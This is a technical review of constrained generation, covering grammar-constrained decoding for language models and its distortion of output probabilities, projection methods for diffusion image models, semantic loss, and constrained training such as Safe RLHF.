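A language model's tokens rarely match the units of a grammar. In *The Parser Already Knows*, Özgü, Wu and colleagues (2026) give the example of a language for bit operations, in which "bv" could be the start of bvand, bvlshr or bvor. The parser advances only when the word is complete, so a second component, the lexer, has to track the partial word.

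Every finished text obeys the grammar, even if a hostile user writes the prompt, because the guarantee depends on the list of allowed tokens and not on the model's probabilities. The guarantee does not cover a text that hits a length limit before the last bracket closes.

The method needs access to the model's token probabilities, which OpenAI's service did not provide when the 2023 work appeared. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic now do the blocking themselves, through structured-output modes that compile a customer's schema into a grammar. *ExtractBench* (2026) tested these modes and found that each supports only part of the JSON Schema standard. A 369-field schema for company filings produced no valid outputs in any of them.

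### How blocking distorts the model's choices

A model might start its answer with token *a* with probability 0.9 and token *b* with probability 0.1. It then completes a valid text with probability 0.01 after *a* and 0.9 after *b*. Both tokens can lead to a valid text, so blocking removes neither, and *a* keeps its probability of 0.9.

Rejection sampling follows the target distribution exactly. Out of 1,000 draws, 900 start with a, and 9 of those are valid. The other 100 start with b, and 90 of those are valid. The share of valid texts that start with a is therefore 9/99, or about 0.09, so blocking produces texts that start with a about ten times as often as it should. *GrammarRL* (2026) explains that the check establishes that a valid ending exists after a token, without measuring how probable that ending is under the model.

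Reddy and colleagues give the general formula. For any valid text,

probability under blocking = model's probability / (α₁ × α₂ × … × αₙ)

with one feasible mass for each step. The model gives valid texts that start with a a total probability of 0.009. No blocking takes place at the first token, so α₁ is 1, and if all the blocking happens at the second step, α₂ is 0.01. Dividing gives 0.9. For b, the same calculation is 0.09/0.9 = 0.1. The target distribution divides both by the same number, Z = 0.099. Blocking divides each text by the feasible masses along its own path, so it favours the openings that the model was least likely to finish properly.

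Özgü and colleagues give an example in which a model writes five binary digits, all 32 strings are equally likely, and the grammar permits only 00000 and the strings that start with 1. Each of these 17 valid strings should have a probability of 1/17. Under blocking, however, the first digit is still 0 half the time, and every later digit must then be 0, so the model writes 00000 half the time.

### Restoring the model's own preferences

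Özgü and colleagues also derive the exact correction. Before rescaling, the sampler would have to multiply each allowed token's probability by the probability that the model would then finish validly without any blocking. The product is 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.009 for a and 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 for b, which restores the ratio of one to ten. Like Z, the second factor is infeasible to compute for a realistic model, so the practical methods estimate it.

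Grammar-aligned decoding uses an algorithm named ASAp, which records dead ends in earlier samples and steers later ones away from them. In the example, the algorithm uses each text that starts with "a" to measure how much of the model's probability after "a" leads to dead ends, and it lowers the weight of "a" accordingly. The weights settle only after many samples.

Sequential Monte Carlo writes many texts, called particles, in parallel. With 1,000 particles, about 900 start with *a* and 100 with *b*. At the next step, the program blocks the invalid tokens and multiplies each particle's weight by its feasible mass, which is 0.01 after *a* and 0.9 after *b*. The *a* particles now have a total weight of 9, and the *b* particles 90. The program then draws 1,000 new particles from the old set in proportion to weight. About 91 of them start with *a*, which is the correct proportion.

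The correction can only reweight the particles it has, so if none starts with b, it cannot produce an output that does. The chance of this is 66 percent with four particles and about 3 percent with 32.

*Grammar Control for Language Learning with Sequential Monte Carlo* (2026) tested these numbers of particles on writing dialogue for language learners, which had to use chosen English grammatical constructions. Small programs scored each partial text. With four particles, an unmodified 8-billion-parameter model did better than an earlier fine-tuned model. With 32, it also did better than a system that combined fine-tuning with guided decoding, and it could reliably produce up to six constructions in one text.

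A different method starts from a finished valid text, cuts it at a random point and rewrites the rest under blocking. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) builds a Metropolis–Hastings sampler from this step. In the example, when the cut falls at the beginning, the sampler always accepts a move from a text starting with *a* to one starting with *b*, but accepts only one in 90 proposed moves from *b* to *a*. Over many moves, the share of texts starting with *a* settles at 0.09. A user can stop at any time and still have a valid text, but stopping early leaves some of the distortion.

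Özgü and colleagues instead learn the correction in advance. For each grammar, their system, SHIM, collects 1,000 texts that the language model wrote without blocking. At every step it records the state of the parser and lexer, the next token, and whether the finished text was valid. A small statistical model learns to predict validity from these records, and during generation SHIM multiplies the probability of each allowed token by the prediction. A wrong prediction can worsen the proportions among valid texts but can't produce an invalid one, because blocked tokens keep a probability of zero.

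On 12 of 14 small grammars for bit-vector formulas, the simplest full version of SHIM came at least as close to the target distribution as plain blocking. It took 2.5 seconds per text on average, compared with 3.0 for blocking and 16.6 for ASAp. ASAp was further from the target than plain blocking on 11 of the grammars, but Özgü and colleagues stopped it after 100 samples, before it could converge. On a full grammar for SQL, the standard language for database queries, ASAp took about 84 minutes for a single query, while SHIM took three to four seconds. The SQL test covered only four queries, and plain blocking came closest to the target on one of them.

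All of these methods restore the relative probabilities that the model originally assigned to valid texts. If the model assigned a higher probability to a valid but wrong answer than to the right one, a perfect correction makes the wrong answer more likely.

### From valid form to valid meaning

A program can be grammatical and still crash. *ChopChop* (2025) describes a general way to enforce constraints beyond grammar. Its system parses the text into a syntax tree, which shows how the parts of the program fit together, and applies a yes-or-no test to the tree. It allows a token only if some completion passes the test, so the finished program is as reliable as the test.

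Type-constrained code generation was an early version of the idea. It maintains an unfinished syntax tree annotated with the type of each expression, and blocks any token that would make a well-typed program impossible. For example, it blocks text as the value of a variable declared as a whole number. The method enforces only types, which Maghera, Arya and colleagues (2026), in *AGDECODE*, regard as its main weakness.

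Their example is a short function in C. It requests memory for a number, with x pointing to that memory, and then stores 16 divided by num there. If the request fails, x points nowhere, and if num is 0, the division is undefined. The code passes type checking despite both mistakes. No later line can repair them, because they happen when the program reaches the statement that stores the result, so the system has to stop the model before it writes that statement.

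AGDecode represents the unfinished program as a tree with holes where the unwritten parts will go. Each node has attributes, such as the type of an expression or the variables defined so far, and rules connect the attributes of neighbouring nodes. The rule for division requires the divisor to be nonzero. AGDecode translates the tree, its holes and the rules into logical formulas and passes them to Z3, an automated solver. Z3 determines whether the holes can be filled so that no run of the program breaks a rule.

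Maghera and colleagues illustrate this with a toy language that can add numbers but not strings. The text so far declares a string variable foo and sets it to "bar". The grammar allows a plus sign next, but a sum that starts with a string has no valid type, whatever comes after the plus sign. The solver therefore finds no way to complete the program, and AGDecode blocks the plus sign.

AGDecode provably allows exactly the right tokens if the solver always reaches an answer. Real solvers sometimes run out of time, so AGDecode has two modes for handling unanswered queries. Conservative mode treats them as a no, so every finished program obeys the rules, but it may block acceptable tokens. Speculative mode treats them as a yes, lets the model continue, and relies on a later query to check the whole text, including the unverified token.

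The experiments ran CodeLlama-13B, a model for writing code, on 77 programming tasks at three temperatures, using speculative mode with a limit of five seconds per query. Between 21.7 and 25.4 percent of the queries timed out. The solver typically took one or two milliseconds to reject a token, but one to two seconds to approve one. Most timeouts occurred in the middle of an expression. If the text ends in `arr[i`, the index could still become any expression that starts with i, and the solver has to consider all of them. Once the statement is complete, few possibilities remain. Maghera and colleagues conclude that checking every token is mostly infeasible, but that checking at the end of each statement can work.

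The evidence that AGDecode makes programs safer consists of examples. In one, the generated function starts with a line that stops the program if the pointer arr is null. With that line removed, AGDecode blocks the bracket that would read from the array. Maghera and colleagues don't report how many of the 77 programs ended up free of the three errors they targeted. Some programs could not be finished safely. Once the model had written an asterisk, which in C reads the memory behind a pointer, it almost never had a safe way to continue, and the prototype can't go back and delete the asterisk. The rules also don't fully describe memory, so a program that passes every check may still misuse memory in other ways.

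### What structured output costs

Reddy and colleagues asked a model to solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 and allowed it to write only a JSON object with the answer. The model wrote 27, which is the value of 2x − 1, an intermediate step. When the same model could write a draft first, it gave the correct answer, 14.

In draft-conditioned constrained decoding, a model first writes a draft without restrictions. Then the same model, or a smaller one, writes the structured output with forbidden outputs blocked and the draft in its prompt. On GSM8K, a collection of school arithmetic problems, the share of answers that were both correct and valid rose from 15.2 to 39.0 percent for a model with 1 billion parameters. Across six models and four datasets, the average rose from 32.9 to 43.5 percent.

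Reddy and colleagues attribute the gain to a larger feasible mass. After a draft that contains the answer, an opening brace is a likely next token, so blocking changes the distribution less. But the draft also lets the model write out calculations, which the schema had prevented. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) emphasises this second explanation, because small models may need to write down partial results. Either effect could explain an improvement over plain blocking.

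In *When Correct Isn't Usable*, Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026) compared blocking against better prompts on three models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The table gives the percentage of GSM8K answers that were both correct and in valid JSON. In AloLab, the team's own system, a stronger model repeatedly examines the smaller model's mistakes and rewrites the prompt.

| Model | Simple JSON prompt | Blocking alone | Basic prompt and blocking | AloLab prompt |
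|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44 | 52 | 20 | 84 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0 | 15 | 23 | 87 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 74 | 33 | 47 | 86 |

Blocking also made generation 3.6 to 8.2 times slower than the baseline without a system prompt. The comparison favours prompting, however, because the prompt in both columns with blocking gave no indication that the output should be JSON. Gemma's zero under the simple prompt is also misleading. It solved 88 percent of the problems but wrapped every answer in formatting marks that the parser rejected and a short program could have removed. All of the researchers work for Alomana, which developed AloLab.

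The delay probably depends more on the software than on blocking itself. In the bit-vector tests by Özgü and colleagues, generation took 3.0 seconds with blocking and 3.4 seconds without it.

In *Constrained Decoding*, Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026) argue that studies often blame blocking for effects of the prompt or format. They prove that blocking cannot lower the chance of a correct answer if the prompt, the expected format and the preceding reasoning stay the same and the correct answer is in the permitted set. The proof uses the same formula that describes the distortion. Blocking divides the probability of the correct answer by numbers that are at most 1, so that probability never falls.

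The theorem and the distortion are compatible. Suppose the correct answer is the one that starts with b. A single attempt without blocking produces it with probability 0.09, counting malformed answers as wrong, and blocking raises that to 0.10. Rejection sampling, which tries again after each malformed answer, would produce it with probability 0.91.

Nguyen and colleagues tested models from four families, keeping the prompt and format fixed. The gains were largest when the grammar included facts about the answer. For a task that asks for the last letters of four names, they restricted the answer to exactly four letters. This restriction and the format rule together raised a 1.7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 60.7 to 66.1 percent.

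*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) reports results that are hard to reconcile with this. Asking for JSON in the prompt changed accuracy by between +5.7 and −3.4 points. Also enforcing the grammar lowered accuracy by a further 1.2 points for Qwen3-8B, 4.4 for gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 for Llama-3.1-8B, on the same task and with the same schema.

Such losses are consistent with the theorem, which covers only the final answer after a fixed piece of reasoning. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy can rise or fall when the grammar also restricts the reasoning. The theorem also assumes that the scorer counts a malformed answer as wrong, and blocking helps less if the scorer accepts correct answers in broken JSON. A developer therefore has to measure the loss in accuracy for the particular model, and letting the model reason freely before the grammar applies seems the safest choice.

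### Why a valid form can carry false or harmful content

In the screw example, `{"total":4024}` satisfies the schema even though the correct total is 4042. *The Constraint Tax* calls this failure "wrong answer, valid schema". This failure can do more damage than malformed output, because the receiving program usually stops with an error when an object is malformed but processes a well-formed wrong number as normal. A developer could narrow the schema until only 4042 fits, but another program would first have to calculate the product.

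Harmful content is harder to exclude. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that blocking could keep prohibited words or patterns out of a text, and they report a preliminary test on film reviews. A finite-state machine can block these without exception, even when a word spans several tokens, but it does not block paraphrases. A schema with a free-text field can also let harmful content through, because instructions for a crime are a valid value for that field.

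A better definition of harm would not be enough either, because constrained decoding blocks a token only when no permitted text can follow it. After "47 × 86 = 40", it can block the digit 2 because the correct result is 4042. But nearly every opening of a harmful text could also begin a harmless one. "The easiest way into a locked house is" can continue with "to call a locksmith". The system would have to intervene at the exact word that makes the text harmful, and nobody has a checker that identifies this word exactly.

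In *Towards Consistent Language Models Using Declarative Constraints*, Mousavi and Termehchy (2023) want users to state rules about meaning in a formal language, as database designers do, for example that every employee is a person. But they expect checks during decoding to catch only some violations. If a model has learned something false about one person, the error can affect what it writes about somebody else, and a program that reads only the output cannot trace the connection. They therefore also propose training the model on the rules, so that its internal representation satisfies them before it writes anything.

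## Forcing images to satisfy a mathematical condition

Because a program can adjust an image slightly, it can turn any image the model produces into a permitted one, as long as a formula describes which images are permitted. Unlike rejection sampling, this works no matter how rare permitted images are.

### The nearest permitted image

Fioretto writes projection, the move to the nearest permitted output, as

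Proj(y) = the x in C that minimises ½‖x − y‖²

where y is the model's picture, C is the permitted set, and ‖x − y‖² is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding pixels.

Suppose four pixels have brightness values of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.4, and the rule requires a total of 2.0. The values add up to 1.6, so the program has to add 0.4. Adding all of it to one pixel gives a squared distance of 0.16 from the original image. Adding 0.1 to each pixel gives 4 × 0.01 = 0.04, and no other way of dividing the 0.4 gives a smaller result. The projection is therefore 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.5, a slightly brighter image with the same differences between its pixels.

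This works well because the permitted set is convex, so the straight line between any two of its members stays inside it. For example, if two pictures each have a total of 2.0, so does any blend of them. A convex set that includes its boundary has exactly one point nearest to any given picture, because if there were two, the point halfway between them would also be in the set and would be nearer than either. Fioretto adds that projection onto a convex set is stable, so a small change in the picture can't cause a large change in the result.

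If every pixel has to be either 0 or 1, a pixel of 0.49 becomes 0, one of 0.51 becomes 1, and one of 0.5 is equally close to both. Two grey pictures that look identical can therefore turn into opposites. For more complicated non-convex sets, finding a nearest point can be hard, so programs often use an approximation or a local search.

### Correcting at every denoising step

The simplest use of projection is to let a diffusion model finish and then correct the result. Christopher, Baek and Fioretto (2024), in *Constrained Synthesis with Projected Diffusion Models*, instead project throughout. Their network estimates the score, which is the direction in which a small change makes a noisy picture more plausible fastest. Each step computes

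new picture = Proj(picture + γ · score + √(2γ) · noise)

where the step size γ shrinks as the picture becomes cleaner. Without the projection, this is an ordinary way of sampling from a diffusion model. The experiments used ten noise levels with 100 steps at each, so a single picture went through about 1,000 projections.

Many small repairs distort a picture less than one large repair because the network can adapt the rest of the picture to them. After a projection midway through the process, the next steps start from a permitted picture and fill in plausible detail around the correction. A single projection at the end leaves no steps to do this. When the repairs are spread out, the late ones are also small, since a small γ can't move the picture far outside the set. Christopher and colleagues prove that the method reaches the permitted set if that set is convex.

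One test of projection used microscope images of a material whose porosity is measured as the number of pixels darker than a threshold. The target porosity levels were far from any in the training data. The projection sorts the pixels by brightness and moves those closest to the threshold across it until the count is right. A diffusion model that received the target porosity as an input often missed it. Projecting at every step met the target exactly, with the same image quality. Projecting only once, at the end, also produced the right count, but the images were too poor to use.

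In another test, the model learned from short films of an object falling under Earth's gravity and had to produce films of it falling under the Moon's. For each frame, the program painted over the object and redrew it at the correct position, which it had computed. The films matched the lunar formula exactly, although no training film did.

The set of images with a fixed number of dark pixels isn't convex, so the convergence proof doesn't apply to it. The count is still always correct, because sorting always finds a valid correction and the last operation is a projection. The guarantee is weaker for planning a path around obstacles, because a general-purpose solver has to search for the nearest collision-free path and could fail. In the experiments, all the projected paths avoided the obstacles on both sets of maps, compared with 77 and 53 percent for an ordinary conditional model. Correcting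 that model's paths once at the end did not raise its rates.

Projection took 383 seconds per path, while the ordinary model took 0.56 seconds. For the material images, the times were 27 and 19 seconds. Christopher and colleagues had not optimised their code, and the path solver ran on slower processors than the network. The method failed to produce usable images of the material when they used a network trained with another common objective, a bound on the likelihood. *Strictly Constrained Generative Modeling via Split Augmented Langevin Sampling* (Blanke, Qu and colleagues, 2026) continues this line of work with a sampler for physical systems that is meant to satisfy known physical laws strictly.

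### Totals that must be exact

Li and colleagues object that the nearest permitted picture can be an implausible one, because projection measures only the distance between pictures and ignores what the model has learned. They constrain the model's distribution first and then sample from it. If the model describes each pixel by a mean and a variance, independently of the others, the constraint shifts the means by

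change in pixel i = shortfall × (variance of pixel i / sum of all variances)

The values in the four-pixel example can be treated as means, with variances of 0.01 for the first two pixels and 0.04 for the last two, where the model's predictions are less certain. The correction then makes up the shortfall of 0.4 by adding 0.04 to each of the first two pixels and 0.16 to each of the last two. The new means are 0.24, 0.44, 0.76 and 0.56, which add up to 2.0. If all the variances are equal, every pixel gets 0.1, as in ordinary projection.

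Li and colleagues altered five image datasets so that every picture obeyed a fixed rule about its overall brightness. Models trained on these pictures still broke the rule. On handwritten digits, three variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a few numbers and rebuild it, broke the rule in 29 to 38 percent of cases. On the other four datasets, diffusion models broke it in at least 99.9 percent of cases. When the constraint was enforced, no output broke the rule.

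The usual measure of image quality, the Fréchet inception distance, compares statistics of generated and real images, and lower is better. It fell from 4.17 to 3.81 on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and by 0.15 to 0.42 points across the four datasets. These gains are small, and Li and colleagues give no error margins for them. The violation rates look worse than they are, because even a brightness error too small to see counts as a violation. With a faster sampler, enforcing the rule only at the last step ensured compliance but did not improve the images. Also enforcing it at selected earlier steps improved them slightly, which is consistent with the argument for spreading out the repair.

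The correction method mattered more on the digits. The constraint layer designed for synthetic tables, which adjusts values one after another, also eliminated violations, but it made the model fit the test data much worse. The log-likelihood (higher is better) fell from −22.4 to −34.5, whereas the constrained distribution raised it to −21.5.

In the three scientific applications, the benefit ranged from slight to large:

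- The charges of the atoms in a crystal must add up to zero. The average error was 0.0245, against 0.0251 for the strongest earlier method, which also enforced neutrality.
- Predictions about chemical processes must conserve mass. For one reactor, the mean squared error was 4.3 (in units of 10⁻⁴), against 18.3 for an unconstrained network and 9.3 for the best competing method.
- The shares of a stock portfolio must add up to one. The ratio of return to risk rose from 1.56 to 1.90, but the baseline already met the constraint, and results varied considerably between runs.

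### Rules about a whole population of images

Projection corrects images one at a time, so it cannot make half of a generator's portraits of surgeons show women. That requires changing how likely the generator is to produce each portrait. Smith, Diamant and Trippe (2025), in *Calibrating Generative Models to Distributional Constraints*, look for the model closest to the original, as measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, among those that meet the target. If women appear in 20 percent of the original portraits, the solution makes each of those portraits 2.5 times as likely and each of the others 0.625 times as likely, which preserves relative probabilities within each group. Imposing this solution exactly is intractable for a real model, so Smith and colleagues approximate it by fine-tuning with a penalty or a reward.

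*Score Correction for Generative Models with Probabilistic Constraints*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, describes DualScore, a method that leaves the original model unchanged. DualScore trains a second network and adds that network's output to the score during sampling. Addition is enough because multiplying a probability by a factor adds the logarithm of that factor to the log-probability, and the score is the slope of the log-probability.

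DualScore is designed for attributes that can't be identified with certainty from a picture. Suppose a classifier mislabels 10 percent of the women and 10 percent of the men in the surgeon portraits. It labels 26 percent of the portraits as women, and about 69 percent of those labels are correct. If a developer selects portraits so that half carry each label, only 36 percent of the selected portraits show women. DualScore instead constrains the distribution of the uncertain labels and reweights the pictures themselves. If w is the true share of women, half the labels are "woman" when 0.9w + 0.1(1 − w) = 0.5, which gives w = 0.5. The correction requires knowing the error rates, which may differ for unusual pictures. DualScore's tests included fairness constraints on pretrained image generators.

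*Debiasing Diffusion Models via Score Guidance* (Tiwary, Verma and Prathosh, 2026) reports a gender imbalance of only 0.001 on a dataset of celebrity faces. Its formal guarantee limits the distance between the average generated image and the average image of a chosen group, but that distance does not determine how many of the generated portraits show women.

### Counting objects

The porosity rule and the condition "exactly twelve cups" both demand an exact number. A program can tell whether a pixel is dark by comparing it with a threshold, but it needs a trained detector to find a cup. An image can't be projected onto the set of pictures that contain twelve cups because nobody has a formula for that set.

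Image generators are bad at producing a requested number of objects from the prompt alone. *NumBench* (Wadhwa, Vatsa and colleagues, 2026) tested nine systems with requests for between 1 and 100 objects. The score is one minus the relative error, so an image with 15 objects instead of 20 scores 0.75. When the prompt named a single kind of object, no commercial system reached 0.75 for requests of up to 25 objects, and none exceeded 0.16 for requests above 75. OpenAI's images dated from early 2025, when ChatGPT still used DALL-E 3, so the test does not cover OpenAI's newer generators.

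Wadhwa and colleagues suggest that objects merge when the model puts them in the same place. If a picture has room for M distinct objects and the model places n of them at random, it loses about n(n − 1)/(2M) of them. With room for 100, it loses on average about 0.4 of ten requested objects and about 4 of thirty. Placing objects on a grid would avoid these collisions, and prompts that asked for a grid scored higher than those that asked for a scene or a random arrangement. This is consistent with the explanation, but the scores could also be higher because objects on a grid are easier to detect.

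Yue and Vance (2026), in *Same Layout, Different Count*, kept the starting noise fixed and changed only the number in the prompt. People then counted the objects in 3,088 images. For requests between 12 and 30, five open models produced exactly the right number in 0 to 21 percent of cases. The object count in Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's images tracked the requested number up to about ten. Beyond that, among pairs whose counts differed, the larger request produced more objects only half the time, the rate expected by chance. The general layout stayed the same while the count changed. Redrawing only the fine detail of the noise changed the count about two-thirds as much as changing the requested number did.

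The model could draw large groups when it received the count as a layout. Yue and Vance arranged cut-outs of the object in a grid, added heavy noise and let the model complete the last 31 of its 40 steps. People counted the requested number of objects in 59 percent of these images, compared with 4 percent of images made from the prompt alone. A model that receives the objects' positions as boxes reached 68 percent. The grid reduced image quality. About two in five images still had the wrong count because nothing forces the later steps to preserve the grid.

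Other methods check the count during generation. All of them are soft constraints, which make the right count more likely but don't guarantee it. *CountDiffusion* (2025) estimates the finished picture from a half-finished one, uses a recognition model to count the objects, and then strengthens or weakens the network's attention to particular regions to add or remove objects. A detector's count is a whole number, so a slight change to the pixels usually leaves it unchanged, and the generator can't use it to work out which changes would help. *D2D* (2025) turns the detector into a function that responds gradually to small changes and uses it to correct counts from 1 to 10. *ATHENA* (2026) adjusts the strength of its steering when the error persists, because wrong counts are hard to correct once they appear. *CountSteer* (2025) shifts the network's internal attention signals and improved accuracy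 by about 4 percent.

Rejecting every picture in which the detector doesn't count twelve cups would impose a hard constraint, but only on the detector's count. Detectors miss objects in crowded pictures, and counting is also difficult for vision-language models, as *Demystifying Numerosity in Diffusion Models* (2025) points out.

### When a classifier replaces the formula

The rule against sexualised images has no formula either, so a developer using projection has to define the set of permitted images by a classifier's score. Christopher and colleagues acknowledge that representing complex constraints for large general-purpose models is still an open problem.

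Projection then works poorly, because it makes the smallest change that satisfies the classifier. Take a colour picture of 512 by 512 pixels, which has 786,432 brightness values between 0 and 1. Suppose a simple classifier multiplies each value by a weight of 0.0025 or −0.0025, adds up the results and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability that the picture is sexual. For this picture the sum is 4, which corresponds to 98 percent. The developer permits only pictures below 3 percent, so the sum has to fall to about −3.5.

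The nearest permitted picture differs from the original by about 0.004 in every value, which is one step on the 256-level scale computers usually use to store brightness. Values with a positive weight decrease and those with a negative weight increase, so together the changes lower the sum by about 7.5.

This permitted set is convex, so the nearest picture is unique and the proofs for projected diffusion apply in full. Real classifiers are more complicated and generally accept sets of pictures that are not convex, so a developer would also lose those proofs. Projecting at every step might change the picture more, because the network tends to remove faint patterns as it denoises, but the final projection can put them back. In the example, the corrected picture meets the formal rule exactly and looks the same to a viewer as the original.

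## Training a model to respect a rule

A developer who has only a classifier or people's judgements can use them to train the model itself instead of correcting its finished outputs. People can often tell which of two replies is more harmful without being able to define harm, and a model can learn from these comparisons without a grammar or formula for harm. Training also adds no computation when the model is used, because the rule is stored in the network's weights, whereas projection has to correct each output separately.

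*A Primal-Dual Formulation for Deep Learning with Constraints* (Nandwani, Pathak and colleagues, 2019) argues that correcting outputs afterwards is bound to be suboptimal if the network was trained without the rules. The paper's networks labelled words in sentences, under rules about which labels can occur together. When training data was scarce, training with the rules reduced violations and also made the labels more accurate than later correction did. On one of the three tasks, recognising names, the network trained this way needed no correction.

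### Semantic loss

Training needs a number that measures how badly the model breaks the rule and that changes gradually as the weights change. *A Semantic Loss Function for Deep Learning with Symbolic Knowledge* (2017) introduced such a number for rules written as logical formulas:

semantic loss = −log( sum of P(y) over every output y that satisfies the formula )

The sum is the probability that an output drawn from the model obeys the rule. It equals Z in Fioretto's formula when there is no soft penalty. The loss is zero when the model is certain to obey the rule, and grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

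Suppose a network decides separately whether each of three labels applies to a picture, with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the rule is that exactly one label applies. The rule holds in three cases:

only the first: 0.7 × 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.504

only the second: 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.054

only the third: 0.3 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.024

The total probability that exactly one label applies is 0.582, so the semantic loss is −ln 0.582, or about 0.54. The remaining 42 percent is the probability that no label applies or several do.

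Increasing the first probability by 0.01 raises the chance of compliance by about 0.005, while increasing either of the others by the same amount lowers it by about 0.004. Training therefore pushes the first probability up and the other two down. When the probabilities are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.05, the chance of compliance is 0.78 and the loss is 0.24.

Semantic loss doesn't depend on knowing the correct label, so a network can use it to learn from unlabelled pictures. The 2017 paper reports results at or near the best of the time on three standard image collections, using few labelled examples. But if the network initially picks the wrong label, semantic loss makes it more confident in that label, so developers combine semantic loss with ordinary training on labelled data.

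Three yes-or-no labels have eight combinations, and thirty have more than a billion. Ahmed, Teso and colleagues note in *Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction* (2024) that computing the sum is #P-hard in general, which means it is at least as hard as counting the solutions of an arbitrary logical formula. Nobody knows a fast method for that.

Many useful formulas have a structure that makes the sum easy. For "exactly one", a program can go through the labels in order and keep only two numbers:

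| After label | No label applies so far | Exactly one applies so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 2 | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | 0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.24 × 0.9 = 0.216 | 0.62 × 0.9 + 0.24 × 0.1 = 0.582 |

A thousand labels would take a thousand such steps. Ahmed and colleagues compile each formula into a circuit of AND and OR gates that does this kind of calculation. Computing time is proportional to the circuit's size, but in the worst case the circuit is exponentially larger than the formula. The method also assumes that the labels are independent. A language model's tokens depend on one another, so multiplying their separate probabilities does not give the probability of a text.

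Nandwani and colleagues avoid the sum by translating logic into simple arithmetic. If A and B have probabilities a and b, "A or B" becomes min(a + b, 1) and "A and B" becomes max(a + b − 1, 0). This is fast but can be far from the true probability. In the example, "at least one label" scores 1 because the probabilities add up to 1, and "both labels" scores 0 for every pair. The rule therefore counts as fully satisfied, although random draws would break it 42 percent of the time. They also offer a translation that uses the larger value for "or" and the smaller for "and", which gives the rule a score of 0.7. The discrepancy matters less if the network reports only labels with a probability above one half, because it would then report just the first.

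Ahmed and colleagues also apply semantic loss to generators. Their constrained adversarial networks extend the standard design, in which a generator is trained against a second network that learns to distinguish its outputs from real data. The semantic loss penalises the generator for any probability it gives to invalid objects, such as game levels that nobody could finish. After training, producing an object takes one ordinary pass through the network, however complicated the rule. The outputs are valid with high probability, but this is not guaranteed.

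### Fixed penalties and stated limits

Developers usually add a measure of violation to the training objective with a fixed weight c:

minimise: task loss + c × average violation

The task loss measures how badly the model does its main job. Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, a paper whose subtitle urges researchers to adopt constraints over fixed penalties, argue that this is often the wrong default for requirements that are not negotiable. They would write the limit into the problem:

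minimise: task loss, subject to average violation ≤ ε

One common way to solve this replaces the fixed weight with a multiplier λ, which usually starts at zero and changes during training. Each round has two steps:

λ ← max(0, λ + η × (average violation − ε))

weights ← weights − r × slope of [task loss + λ × (average violation − ε)]

Here η and r are step sizes. Suppose the limit on violations is 1 percent, η is 10 and the model breaks the rule 5 percent of the time. The multiplier λ then rises by 10 × (0.05 − 0.01) = 0.4 per round, which gives the rule increasing weight in training. Once violations drop to 0.4 percent, λ falls by 0.06 per round and the task regains weight. If η = 0, λ stays constant and the method becomes a fixed penalty.

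Sometimes no fixed penalty weight gives the right answer. In an example that Ramirez and colleagues adapt, the model has a single adjustable number x between 0 and 90 degrees, the task loss is cos x and the violation is sin x. If the limit on the violation is 0.5, the best permitted choice is 30 degrees, with a task loss of 0.87. A penalty with fixed weight c minimises cos x + c sin x, and the minimum is always at one end of the range. For c below 1, it is at 90 degrees, where the violation is twice the limit. For c above 1, it is at 0 degrees, where the violation is zero but the task loss is higher than necessary. The multiplier method found the correct x at every limit they tried, but it needed a damped update because the plain version does not converge on this problem.

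Finding a good penalty weight can also take many attempts. For a network in which at least half of the weights had to be zero, a search over penalties took seven complete training runs, while a constrained method can solve the same problem in one. In another test, the average predicted probability of a class had to be at least 70 percent. None of 20 penalty weights came within one percentage point of that target, but 15 of 20 step sizes for the multiplier did. The multiplier method reached 84 percent accuracy, compared with 74 percent for the nearest penalty weight that met the limit. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search might well find a suitable penalty weight, so this result is evidence that multipliers are easier to tune, not that penalties cannot work. The tests were also small, with training runs of a few seconds to eight minutes.

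They also argue that a stated limit improves accountability, because anyone can check whether a model meets it, and raising it is a visible decision. Lowering a penalty weight relaxes the rule just as much but looks like routine tuning. This argument holds even where a penalty would produce an equally good model.

In the multiplier method, λ fluctuates because training estimates the violation from small batches of examples. A limit met on the training data also may not hold on new data. Ramirez and colleagues reply that penalties have the same weakness. Some language-model researchers disagree with them, and *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) proposes a fixed penalty for limiting harmful replies.

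### Preference training with a limit on harm

Chatbot developers commonly use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of replies, and a reward model learns to predict their choices. Developers then train the language model to write replies that the reward model scores highly. Many models learn both to be helpful and to refuse requests this way. These aims can conflict because refusing avoids harm but often doesn't help the user.

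Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, separated them. Crowdworkers ranked replies once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness, and marked each reply as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories. The reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings by fitting

P(people prefer reply A to reply B) = 1 / (1 + exp(R(B) − R(A)))

where R is the score it gives to a reply. A second network, the cost model, learned from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. Its score C is meant to be positive for harmful replies and negative for harmless ones. It is the learned proxy in this scheme, taking the place of the violation measure.

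Dai, Pan and colleagues first state the goal as a hard constraint: maximise the average reward while C stays at or below zero for every reply. They consider this difficult to achieve with reinforcement learning, so they limit the average instead:

maximise: average R, subject to average C + d ≤ 0

where d controls how strict the limit is. A multiplier rises and falls with the average cost, as in the general method. *Safe RLHF-V* (2025) extends the scheme to models that also handle images. It applies the update to the logarithm of λ, which keeps λ positive, and estimates the cost with a moving average.

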